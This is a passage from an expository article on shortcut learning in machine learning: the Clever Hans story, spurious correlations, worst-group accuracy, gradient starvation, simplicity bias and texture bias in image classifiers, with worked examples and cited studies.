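# Content versus context in machine learning: models that rely on surface cues and cannot explain their outputs

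## The problem and its terms

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples, so that nobody has to write its rules by hand. A model can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task. It may recognise cows by the grass under them, or pneumonia by a mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut. One way to describe the failure is that the model has picked up content, the things a program can read directly off its input, but missed context, the relations, setting and purpose that give the input its meaning. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they work on any data that resemble the examples, and because most models come with no reliable explanation of how they reached an answer. Psychologists faced the same two difficulties more than a century ago when they studied the horse Clever Hans.

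### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, spent four years teaching him arithmetic, spelling and music. He answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched him over two long sessions and said they found no trick and no unintended signal of a familiar kind. Hans could answer strangers' questions correctly even when von Osten was away.

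*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German original 1907) describes tests that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst and two colleagues ran on the horse Hans in October and November 1904. They showed Hans cards with numbers on them. He tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. They then fitted him with large blinders. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not.

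Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up, barely visibly, and Hans stopped. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but deliberately stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14 times. Bringing in new questioners had never exposed this reliance on posture, since a stranger who knew the answer and stood in view gave the same signal as von Osten. Exposing it required changing one condition while keeping the rest fixed, which is called a counterfactual test in machine learning.

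Von Osten thought Hans could hear "inner speech", the faint sound of a question that someone asks silently. In his tests, 95% of Hans's answers were wrong in the 20 trials where he had supposedly blocked the sound, and none were wrong in the 28 where he had not. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers even with the sound supposedly blocked, and he did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, so von Osten's explanation was unfaithful, although it was sincere and plausible.

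In machine learning, the "Clever Hans effect" now refers to a model's reliance on surface cues. One image classifier, for example, turned out to recognise photographs of horses by a source tag printed on them.

### Training, testing and shortcuts

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as pictures into cows and camels. Its makers start with examples whose category, or label, people already know. They randomly split these examples into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back to check the model on new examples.

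The model is usually a neural network, a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before, using many adjustable numbers. John Launchbury, an office director at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, called such networks "spreadsheets on steroids" in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The numbers start out random, and so do the answers. For each example, a formula compares the output with the label and returns a loss, which is small when the model gave the right label a high probability and large when it did not. Training adjusts the numbers a little to reduce the loss and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times, by Launchbury's account. This lowers the average loss over the training set, but that average does not show why an answer was right.

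When several rules fit the training data, a test set split from the same data does not show which one a model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A random split gives the test set the same regularities as the training set, including accidental ones, so more pictures of the same kind could not separate the three rules. Pictures with the shapes in new positions could separate them, and on these the network fell to random guessing because it had learned position.

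Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested set of rules. Only some possible rules fit the training set, and some of those overfit, meaning they fail on new examples of the same kind. The rest pass the ordinary test, but some of them fail when conditions change, and those are the shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. People recognize objects by shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the feature to use.

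A core feature is a property that determines the right answer even when conditions change, such as shape for stars and moons. A spurious correlation is an association between some other property and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

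Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. Split the input $z$ into two parts, $z = (z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}})$, and let $y$ be the label. Examples follow a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ during training and another, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$, once the model is in use. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ under } \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ under } \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}},$$

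where $\perp$ means statistical independence and the bar means "given". In words: during training, someone who already knows the core part can still learn something about the label from the spurious part. In deployment they can learn nothing more from it. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part.

### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal. Its test score can then be misleading.

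Suppose the training set and the test set each contain images of 500 cows and 500 camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One rule labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. Another rule uses the animal's shape, which is harder to recognize, and is right 92% of the time for every combination of animal and background.

| Group | Pictures | Background rule right | Shape rule right |
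|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

Anyone who chooses by test score will pick the background rule, which classifies 30 more test pictures correctly but gets every cow on sand wrong.

In this example, the most accurate rule that combines shape and background gives the same labels as the rule that uses background alone. Among the pictures in which the shape reads as a cow, those on grass show 437 cows and 2 camels, while those on sand show 23 cows and 38 camels. Camels on sand are so common that the misread ones outnumber the real cows, so the most accurate answer for a cow-shaped animal on sand is "camel". By the same arithmetic, the most accurate answer for a camel-shaped animal on grass is "cow".

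The same counts satisfy the formal definition. A cow-like shape alone makes "cow" 92% likely. Grass in the background raises that probability to 99.5%, and sand lowers it to 38%. If the classifier later meets both animals equally often on both backgrounds, the probability given the shape stays at 92% on either background, and the background rule is right half the time. The background rule's accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual background, so the shape rule becomes more accurate once that share falls below 92%. If the share never falls, the background is the better guide on average. Calling the background rule wrong therefore assumes that the classifier is meant to recognize cows away from pasture too.

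The remedy on the measuring side is to stop averaging. In a survey of spurious correlations, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, sort examples into groups $g$ by label and cue together, as the table does, and contrast two quantities. With $p_g$ for a group's share of the data and $L_g$ for the model's average loss within it, they amount to

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g.$$

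Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the pictures, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses only 2.5 points of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, is 0% for the background rule and 92% for the shape rule, which reverses their ranking by average accuracy. However, someone must suspect that the grass matters before they can sort pictures by it. The measure is also imprecise for small groups, since one picture in a group of 25 changes the result by four points.

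Tanaka and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in a setting where they knew which information was irrelevant. Their models predicted how often one of two search procedures would beat the other on a mathematical problem. Both procedures use only the order of the problem's values, so stretching the scale while keeping the order does not change their behaviour. A model given all the available features reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation its predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching does not alter scored 0.45 on both, which was worse than the first model on the original problems but better on the stretched ones.

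The formal definition is narrower than common usage, though. In the stars and moons example, shape fully determines the label, so position adds no information even in training, yet the network relied on position. A model can learn a shortcut because it improves accuracy or because it is easy to learn.

### What "context" means

Results on real photographs support the thought experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives examples of recognition systems that identify cows correctly on Alpine pasture but miss or misdescribe them at the seaside. For one picture of a cow on a beach, the highest-scoring descriptions were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no mention of the cow.

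Computer vision researchers commonly use "context" to mean the scene around an object. Beery and colleagues call the beach an uncommon "context" for a cow, and Geirhos and colleagues write that many models base their predictions on context. "Background" is the safer term for this. The background is part of the image's pixels, like everything else in the picture. When it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about, it is a surface cue, just as a texture, a watermark or a giveaway word would be. A classifier that depends on grass therefore uses context in the vision researchers' sense, but misses it in the wider sense of relations, setting and purpose.

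The problem arises when a rule uses a piece of content in isolation. In "the film was not good", the word "good" is a surface cue for praise, but the sentence's meaning depends on how that word relates to "not". Using content is not itself a mistake, since the outline of a cow is also content, and it is the core feature.

### The demand for context and explanation

The demand that models use context and explain themselves comes partly from DARPA's account of AI in "three waves", which Launchbury sets out in an article in Technica Curiosa. The first wave consisted of rules that experts wrote by hand, as in tax software. The second was statistical learning, which is good at telling one face or vowel from another but has no real grasp of the task's context. The third, still to come, would be "contextual adaptation", in which systems build explanatory models of the world. In *Powerful But Limited*,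 a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar described the second wave as having "no contextual capability". In September 2018 DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes under the third-wave banner, arguing that second-wave systems adapt poorly to changing conditions and cannot explain their results to users. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, a report from a US defence information centre, DARPA's Highnam calls the third wave simply "explain".

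This is a funder's case for a research programme, and it rests on examples more than on measurements. It also treats basing an answer on the relevant features and giving reasons for that answer as a single ability, though a system can do one without the other. In Launchbury's example, a second-wave system asked why a picture shows a cat could say only that "cat" came out of the calculation with the highest probability. He would prefer an answer that listed ears, paws and fur, but such a list would satisfy the person asking whether or not the ears played any part in the calculation. Von Osten could also give reasons for his horse's answers. Language models now write such lists on request, but it remains open whether the lists describe what produced the output.

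Models therefore rely on the wrong cues and also come without a faithful account of what they rely on. A chest X-ray classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe had both faults. It detected pneumonia well at a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. This was because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. A radiologist with a faithful account of the classifier's decisions could have objected to the token at once, but there was no such account, so the fault stayed hidden until scans arrived from other hospitals.

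Reliance on surface cues also makes a model's outputs harder to explain. A high score can lead people to assume that the model reached its answers for the same reasons they would have. The model may have used a cue that nobody would think to ask about, since some of the patterns that networks use are almost invisible to the human eye. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals, and argue that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They add that networks may well have such abilities. The rule only requires whoever claims that a network has one to provide the evidence, and a good score on familiar data is not enough.

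Relying on surface cues and being unable to explain outputs are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. "Grass means cow" is a rule that anyone can read and check, but it is still a shortcut. A network that recognizes cows by their shape, and does so reliably on sand, grass and snow, may use millions of small calculations that nobody can restate in terms a person could follow. Counterfactual tests can then give good grounds for trusting its answers under the conditions tested, without showing how it reaches them.

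## Why training favours the easy cue

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the average loss. A cue that lowers the loss quickly therefore gains weight quickly, whether or not it defines the task. A model with two weights can show how this produces a shortcut.

### A worked example

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature $x_c$ always equals $y$. The surface feature $x_s$ has size 5, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the examples and is the opposite in the other 10%. The model computes a score, $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and predicts the label from the score's sign. Its margin on an example is $m = y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and a gradient step of size $s$ changes the weight on a feature $x$ by

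$$\Delta w = s \times \text{average of } (p\,y\,x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label.

When both weights are zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every example. The average of $y x_c$ is 1, and the average of $y x_s$ is $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5 = 4$. The first step therefore gives

$$w_c = 0.5s, \qquad w_s = 2s.$$

The margin is $0.5s + 5 \times 2s = 10.5s$ where the two features agree and $0.5s - 5 \times 2s = -9.5s$ where they conflict. After one step the model is right on the 90% of examples where they agree and wrong on the rest, although the same step without the surface feature would have classified every example correctly. The surface feature is less reliable, but it contributes 20 times as much to the score as the core feature because its size counts twice, once in the gradient and again when the model multiplies the new weight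 by the feature.

Further training slowly corrects the model's reliance on the surface cue. With a step size of 0.1, the surface weight rises to about 0.4 in the first dozen steps. By then the agreeing examples have little loss left, and the conflicting ones begin to lower the surface weight while still raising the core weight. The model classifies the conflicting examples correctly after roughly 100 steps, when the core weight exceeds five times the surface weight. If training stops after 50 steps, the model still follows the surface cue.

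The end point of training is different again. When some weights classify every example correctly, a linear model trained in this way approaches the maximum-margin solution, a result on which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, build their analysis. That solution is the smallest set of weights, by sum of squares, that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here it must satisfy

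$$w_c + 5w_s \geq 1, \qquad w_c - 5w_s \geq 1.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$, which uses only the core feature. So in this example the shortcut comes from the path training takes and from stopping after a finite time.

### Effects of the data and effects of the learner

This conclusion changes if the core feature is noisy. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the surface feature's. No weights now fit every example, so the loss is lowest at finite weights. Each feature then adds the logarithm of its odds of being right to the score, which is $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the core feature and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ for the surface feature. The fully trained model uses both features, and when they conflict it follows the core feature with only 68% confidence.

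If the core feature is right only 85% of the time, its contribution falls to 1.7, and the fully trained model follows the surface feature whenever the two features conflict. Neither longer training nor more data of the same kind can change that. The cows and camels were such a case, because the background predicted the label better than the shape did.

A shortcut can therefore come from the data, when the most accurate rule for the training distribution relies on the cue. It can also come from the learner, when the trained model relies on the cue more than that rule does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measure the learner's part by subtraction:

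$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

Reliance here is how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut feature minus how closely they follow the core feature, measured over a grid of 900 test points. Hermann and colleagues generated the data, so they could compute the optimal classifier, which is the most accurate one possible.

The researchers varied two properties that natural images mix together: predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right label, and availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. They made one feature more available relative to another by multiplying it by a larger factor, like the 5 in the worked example, or by passing the other feature through nonlinear transformations. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time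 but amplified 64 times as much, multilayer networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models after training, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create one. This is consistent with the worked example, where a linear model favours the surface feature for 100 steps, because that preference is temporary. They also prove that the bias occurs in networks with a common nonlinear unit but not in linear networks, although the proof covers only very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations.

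Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, this happened even if the circle was less predictive. The researchers suggest that networks may favour backgrounds over objects for the same reason, since a background usually covers more pixels. Texture also covers a large area, but this experiment does not show whether image classifiers prefer it in natural photographs.

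### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy because the rule it requires has a simple shape. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. One piece is enough if one class always has positive values and the other negative values, but the boundary needs six if the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find rules with fewer pieces.

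To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from other examples, so that the feature no longer carried any information about the label. One of their datasets had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and each of the 250 predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks still separated the classes perfectly after all 249 complex features were randomized, but did no better than chance after the simple one was. The networks could have learned the complex features, since networks trained without the simple feature used them to reach 100% accuracy.

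Image networks also relied on the easier cue. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and changing the vehicle had no effect on their outputs. Given only the vehicles, one of these networks classified 95.4% of them correctly.

So far, relying on one half of the picture did not lower the networks' accuracy on ordinary test data, because either half was enough to classify the picture. Relying on the simple feature did lower accuracy in another experiment, where Shah and colleagues made that feature only 95% predictive and kept the complex features at 100%. Networks trained on these data scored about 95% on the ordinary test and 50% when the simple feature was randomized. A search over four training settings, including the learning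 rate, did not improve the results. This is strong evidence that the learner contributes to the preference for simple features, since the same networks could learn the more accurate rule from the same number of examples.

However, this evidence comes from partly synthetic datasets. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers used such data because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. A natural photograph does not divide into a simple half and a complex half. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that if spurious features in real data tend to be simple, simplicity bias would explain why networks depend on them so heavily.

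### Gradient starvation

The formula for the gradient step suggests why a network might leave 249 perfect features unused. Each example's contribution to a weight is multiplied by $p$, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Once one feature has brought $p$ close to zero, the example contributes almost nothing to the learning of any other feature. In the worked example, the average contribution to the core weight falls from 0.5 at the first step to about 0.17 a dozen steps later. The core feature is as informative as before, but the surface feature has already removed most of the loss that would have driven the model to learn it.

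The name for this effect comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features starving rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give it a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be how strongly the trained network responds to another. The first feature starves the second if

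$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens what the network learns about the other. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur together in the same examples. The proof treats a network as approximately linear in its weights and considers only two features at a time.

One of their experiments shows how small a change in the data can trigger the effect. They trained a small network on two classes of points that formed interlocking curves, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, which left its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimizer and adding the usual safeguards against overfitting made no difference.

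Pezeshki and colleagues found a larger effect in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. A standard network classified 94.61% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 40.35% of those showing blond men, its worst group. Adding a penalty on large output scores, which keeps the model from becoming so confident that the gradient vanishes, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24% and lowered overall accuracy by three points. This result supports the proposed mechanism but does not isolate it, because they also tuned the penalty separately for each class.

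Hair colour is visible in the pictures, so a classifier can be accurate without using gender. As with the stars and moons, the surface cue adds nothing. Puli and colleagues use this point to dispute the common view that models learn shortcuts because shortcuts improve prediction on the training distribution. Something about the learner must therefore explain why it relies on the cue, and they trace this to the loss function.

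### The loss function

Puli and colleagues used a setting very close to the worked example. The core feature was always right, and the surface feature was right 90% of the time but had size 10. They added 298 features of random noise and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The surface feature was right only 10% of the time in the test data. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but after 50,000 passes through the data its test accuracy was still below 40%. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the surface feature agreed with the label and on about 30% of those where it did not.

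Longer training did not help because the maximum-margin solution itself now relies on the surface feature. That feature is so large that a small weight on it gives a big margin on the agreeing examples. The model can fit the exceptions using the noise features, because each exception has a nearly unique pattern of noise. Adding these patterns together gives weights that raise the margins of the exceptions in proportion to the number of noise features, but change the margins of the other examples only by about the square root of that number. When exceptions are few and noise features are many, using the surface feature and memorizing the exceptions takes smaller weights than using the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove this for a surface feature that is large enough and exceptions that make up less than a tenth of the data.

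The memorized patterns don't help on new examples, so the model makes no mistakes in training but fails on test examples where the cues conflict. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped relying on its shortcut. The finding also limits what the two-feature example can show, because real inputs contain many irrelevant details that a model could memorize. The inputs in Hermann and colleagues' main experiments contained only the two features, which may partly explain why their linear models showed so little bias.

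The logistic loss permits this solution because it keeps falling as margins grow, whether or not they are equal. A model that relies on a surface feature has large margins where the feature agrees with the label and small ones where it does not. If training required the same margin on every example, the two-feature case would give $w_c + 5w_s = w_c - 5w_s$, so $w_s$ would have to be 0. Puli and colleagues prove that the same requirement removes the surface feature and all the noise features in their larger setting, provided that there are more examples than features. They base new loss functions on this result.

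### Where in the network the shortcut arises

A shortcut might arise in any layer of a deep network. An early layer could fail to extract the core feature, or a late layer could receive it and not use it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated these possibilities by training pairs of image networks at the same time, one on clean data and the other on data with an added spurious correlation. Each pair shared some layers, which learned from only one of the two datasets. The training was otherwise the same, so a difference in errors on clean test data had to come from what particular layers had learned.

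The researchers divided each network into six blocks and measured two quantities. Spurious feature encoding is how much the error falls when a set of blocks learns from clean data while the later blocks learn from skewed data. Core feature forgetting is the extra error that remains when a set of blocks learns from skewed data and the later blocks learn from clean data. The spurious correlations came from a small handwritten digit in the corner of a picture, the background behind a bird, and the link between gender and hair colour. The digit had the largest effect. In VGG-11, an older network design, it raised the error on clean pictures from 7.2% to 52.4%.

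No single block accounted for the whole effect in any network. Shallower layers mostly encoded the spurious feature and deeper layers mostly lost the core one, but the depth of encoding varied with the cue. In one network, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the corner digit. For gender, which is harder to read from pixels than a digit, encoding peaked in the fifth block of all four networks. The dataset and the network's design together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding occurred.

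Forgetting was more uniform, with the final layer, which turns the extracted features into an answer, accounting for 67% to 88% of it when the spurious correlation was strong. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading word, because letting only the final layer learn from clean data removed most of the extra error, so the earlier layers must still have carried most of the information about the core feature. These networks had already learned general features from a large collection of photographs before they saw the skewed data, which probably helped. Shah and colleagues found that changing the vehicle made no difference to their networks' outputs, but this evidence suggests that a feature can have no effect on the output even when earlier layers still represent it.

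### Whether using the cue is a mistake

A statistician could object that a model should use every cue that predicts the label, since discarding one cannot improve the best achievable predictions on the training distribution. This objection applies to a standard test in which a model must tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the digits are coloured. The test's designers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a perfect reader of digits would score 75%. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. Pezeshki and colleagues found that a standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on test data where the colours were mostly reversed. They present the result as a case of gradient starvation, but colour was the better cue in training, and even an ideal learner would have followed it whenever colour and shape disagreed.

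The objection does not apply when a model falls short of the statistical optimum. The networks that relied on a simple feature scored 95% when 100% was possible, and Puli and colleagues' linear model used the surface feature even though the best rule available to it did not.

The training data never fully specify the task. People want the model to work in other places and times too, and nothing in the training set shows which correlations will last. Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to play chess or to read arrows, and both rules fit the book perfectly, but only playing chess works on a board without arrows. They see no harm in learning the arrows as such, but a network that has learned them has no error left from which to learn chess. Geirhos and colleagues find related problems in education and animal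 psychology, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems.

This situation, in which several rules do equally well on the available data but would behave differently elsewhere, is called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a general problem for trust in trained models. In the worked example, every pair of weights with $w_c$ greater than five times the size of $w_s$ correctly classifies all the training examples and all the test examples drawn in the same way. Which pair a model ends up with depends on factors such as the starting weights, the step size and when training stops.

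The number of examples used for each step may also affect how strongly training favours the shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) predict that computing each step from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the core feature. On coloured digits with correct labels, both methods fitted the training set perfectly. The whole-set network scored 97.10% on the ordinary test and the small-batch network 98.06%. Colour alone would have given about 90%, so both must have relied partly on the digits. Li and colleagues also report that their measure of shortcut bias fell with smaller batches and rose when they added noise to the images. The theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features, and the experiments cover one small dataset. The prediction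 is easy to check on other data, though, because anyone training a model can change the batch size.

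## Image classifiers: texture, background and marks of origin

The experiments on training mostly used cues that researchers had planted, such as a digit above a truck. Photographs and X-rays also naturally contain cues that can predict the label, such as the texture of an object's surface, the scene behind it, and traces left by the camera, scanner or hospital that produced the image.

Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image and combine the filters' responses in later layers. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

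### Cats with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not reveal which one a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture indicate different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. All four networks in the study classified all of these pictures correctly.

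A style-transfer program then combined the pictures in pairs. To make a cat with elephant skin, the program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's features appear in the same places as in the photograph of the cat, and occur together about as often as in the picture of the skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's grey wrinkles. The researchers made 1,280 such images, 80 for each category.

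People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of the 16 categories, and the networks classified the same images. "Cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The researchers left all other answers out of the comparison, which gives

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

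The formula leaves out how often a network gave neither answer. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this for a ResNet-50 they had trained. It chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose something else for the remaining 40%. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

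### How far small patches can go

A network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape, as Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, demonstrated. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that see an image only through small square patches. For each patch $x_i$, the network computes a score $e_c(x_i)$ for every category $c$. The score for the whole image is the average over its $N$ patches:

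$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c(x_i).$$

The average stays the same however the patches are arranged, so a BagNet cannot use the arrangement. Five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle. Yet a BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, included the correct category in its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet's test photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, the same as for AlexNet, an early deep CNN. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 93%.

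BagNets also make it easy to see which image patches influenced a classification. They often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognized book jackets mainly by the lettering and so confused them with printed T-shirts and websites.

These results show that small patches contain enough information to predict most ImageNet labels. Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary CNNs classify images this way, and the results varied by network. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older design, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled the images into textures that people found much harder to recognize. Masking two areas more than 30 pixels apart affected VGG-16 by nearly the sum of the effects of masking each one separately. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted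 more.

A small patch can also contain more than texture, such as an eye, a beak or the edge of a paddle. Most of the BagNets' evidence came from around the shapes of objects.

### Changing the training data

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, training on them does little to make a network learn anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed most of the link between local texture and category but usually preserved the object's overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained on this collection, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the bias toward texture cannot be a fixed property of it.

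BagNets were used to test whether stylizing the pictures had removed the local cues. When trained and tested on the stylized pictures, the BagNet with 33-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of 48.9%, meaning that the right category was among its five best guesses that often. The figure was 10.0% for a BagNet with 9-pixel patches and 79.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of an image.

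The method worked best as a repair when combined with ordinary training. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images correctly classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs on its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one raised accuracy to 76.7%. It also improved the score on a separate test of locating objects from 70.7 to 75.1. The 81% figure, however, comes from the less accurate network trained only on stylized images. That network handled noise, contrast changes and most other distortions better than the standard one, but did worse on blurred pictures.

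Hermann and colleagues traced part of the texture preference to a routine step in training. To get more variety from the same photographs, researchers usually train networks on random crops, some covering only 8% of the picture. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Replacing random crops with crops from the centre raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Randomly distorting colours, blurring images and adding noise also raised it. Combining all these changes with crops of at least 64% of the picture and longer training raised the shape bias to 62.2% without any paintings.

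This lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 71.1% but raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories from 22.4% to 30.5%. Texture is therefore useful for classifying ImageNet's own photographs, where, for instance, a network must distinguish many dog breeds of similar shape.

CNNs can also learn shape when the task requires it. The same researchers trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

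### Preferring a cue and depending on it

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, but not whether the network can classify images without that cue. In most photographs the cues agree, and either may be enough. Suppose a network gives three points to the category that the texture indicates and two to the category that the shape indicates, then picks the category with the most points. It classifies every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias is zero. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network still picks "cat", which has two points.

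In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have confused preference with dependence, and they make three criticisms of the original experiment. First, style transfer copied more than texture, because the "texture" of a chair included colours and pieces of the chair's outline. Second, the program spread the texture over the whole image, including the background, which gave the texture category a larger area than the shape category. Area influences networks, as the experiment with the circle and the square showed. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

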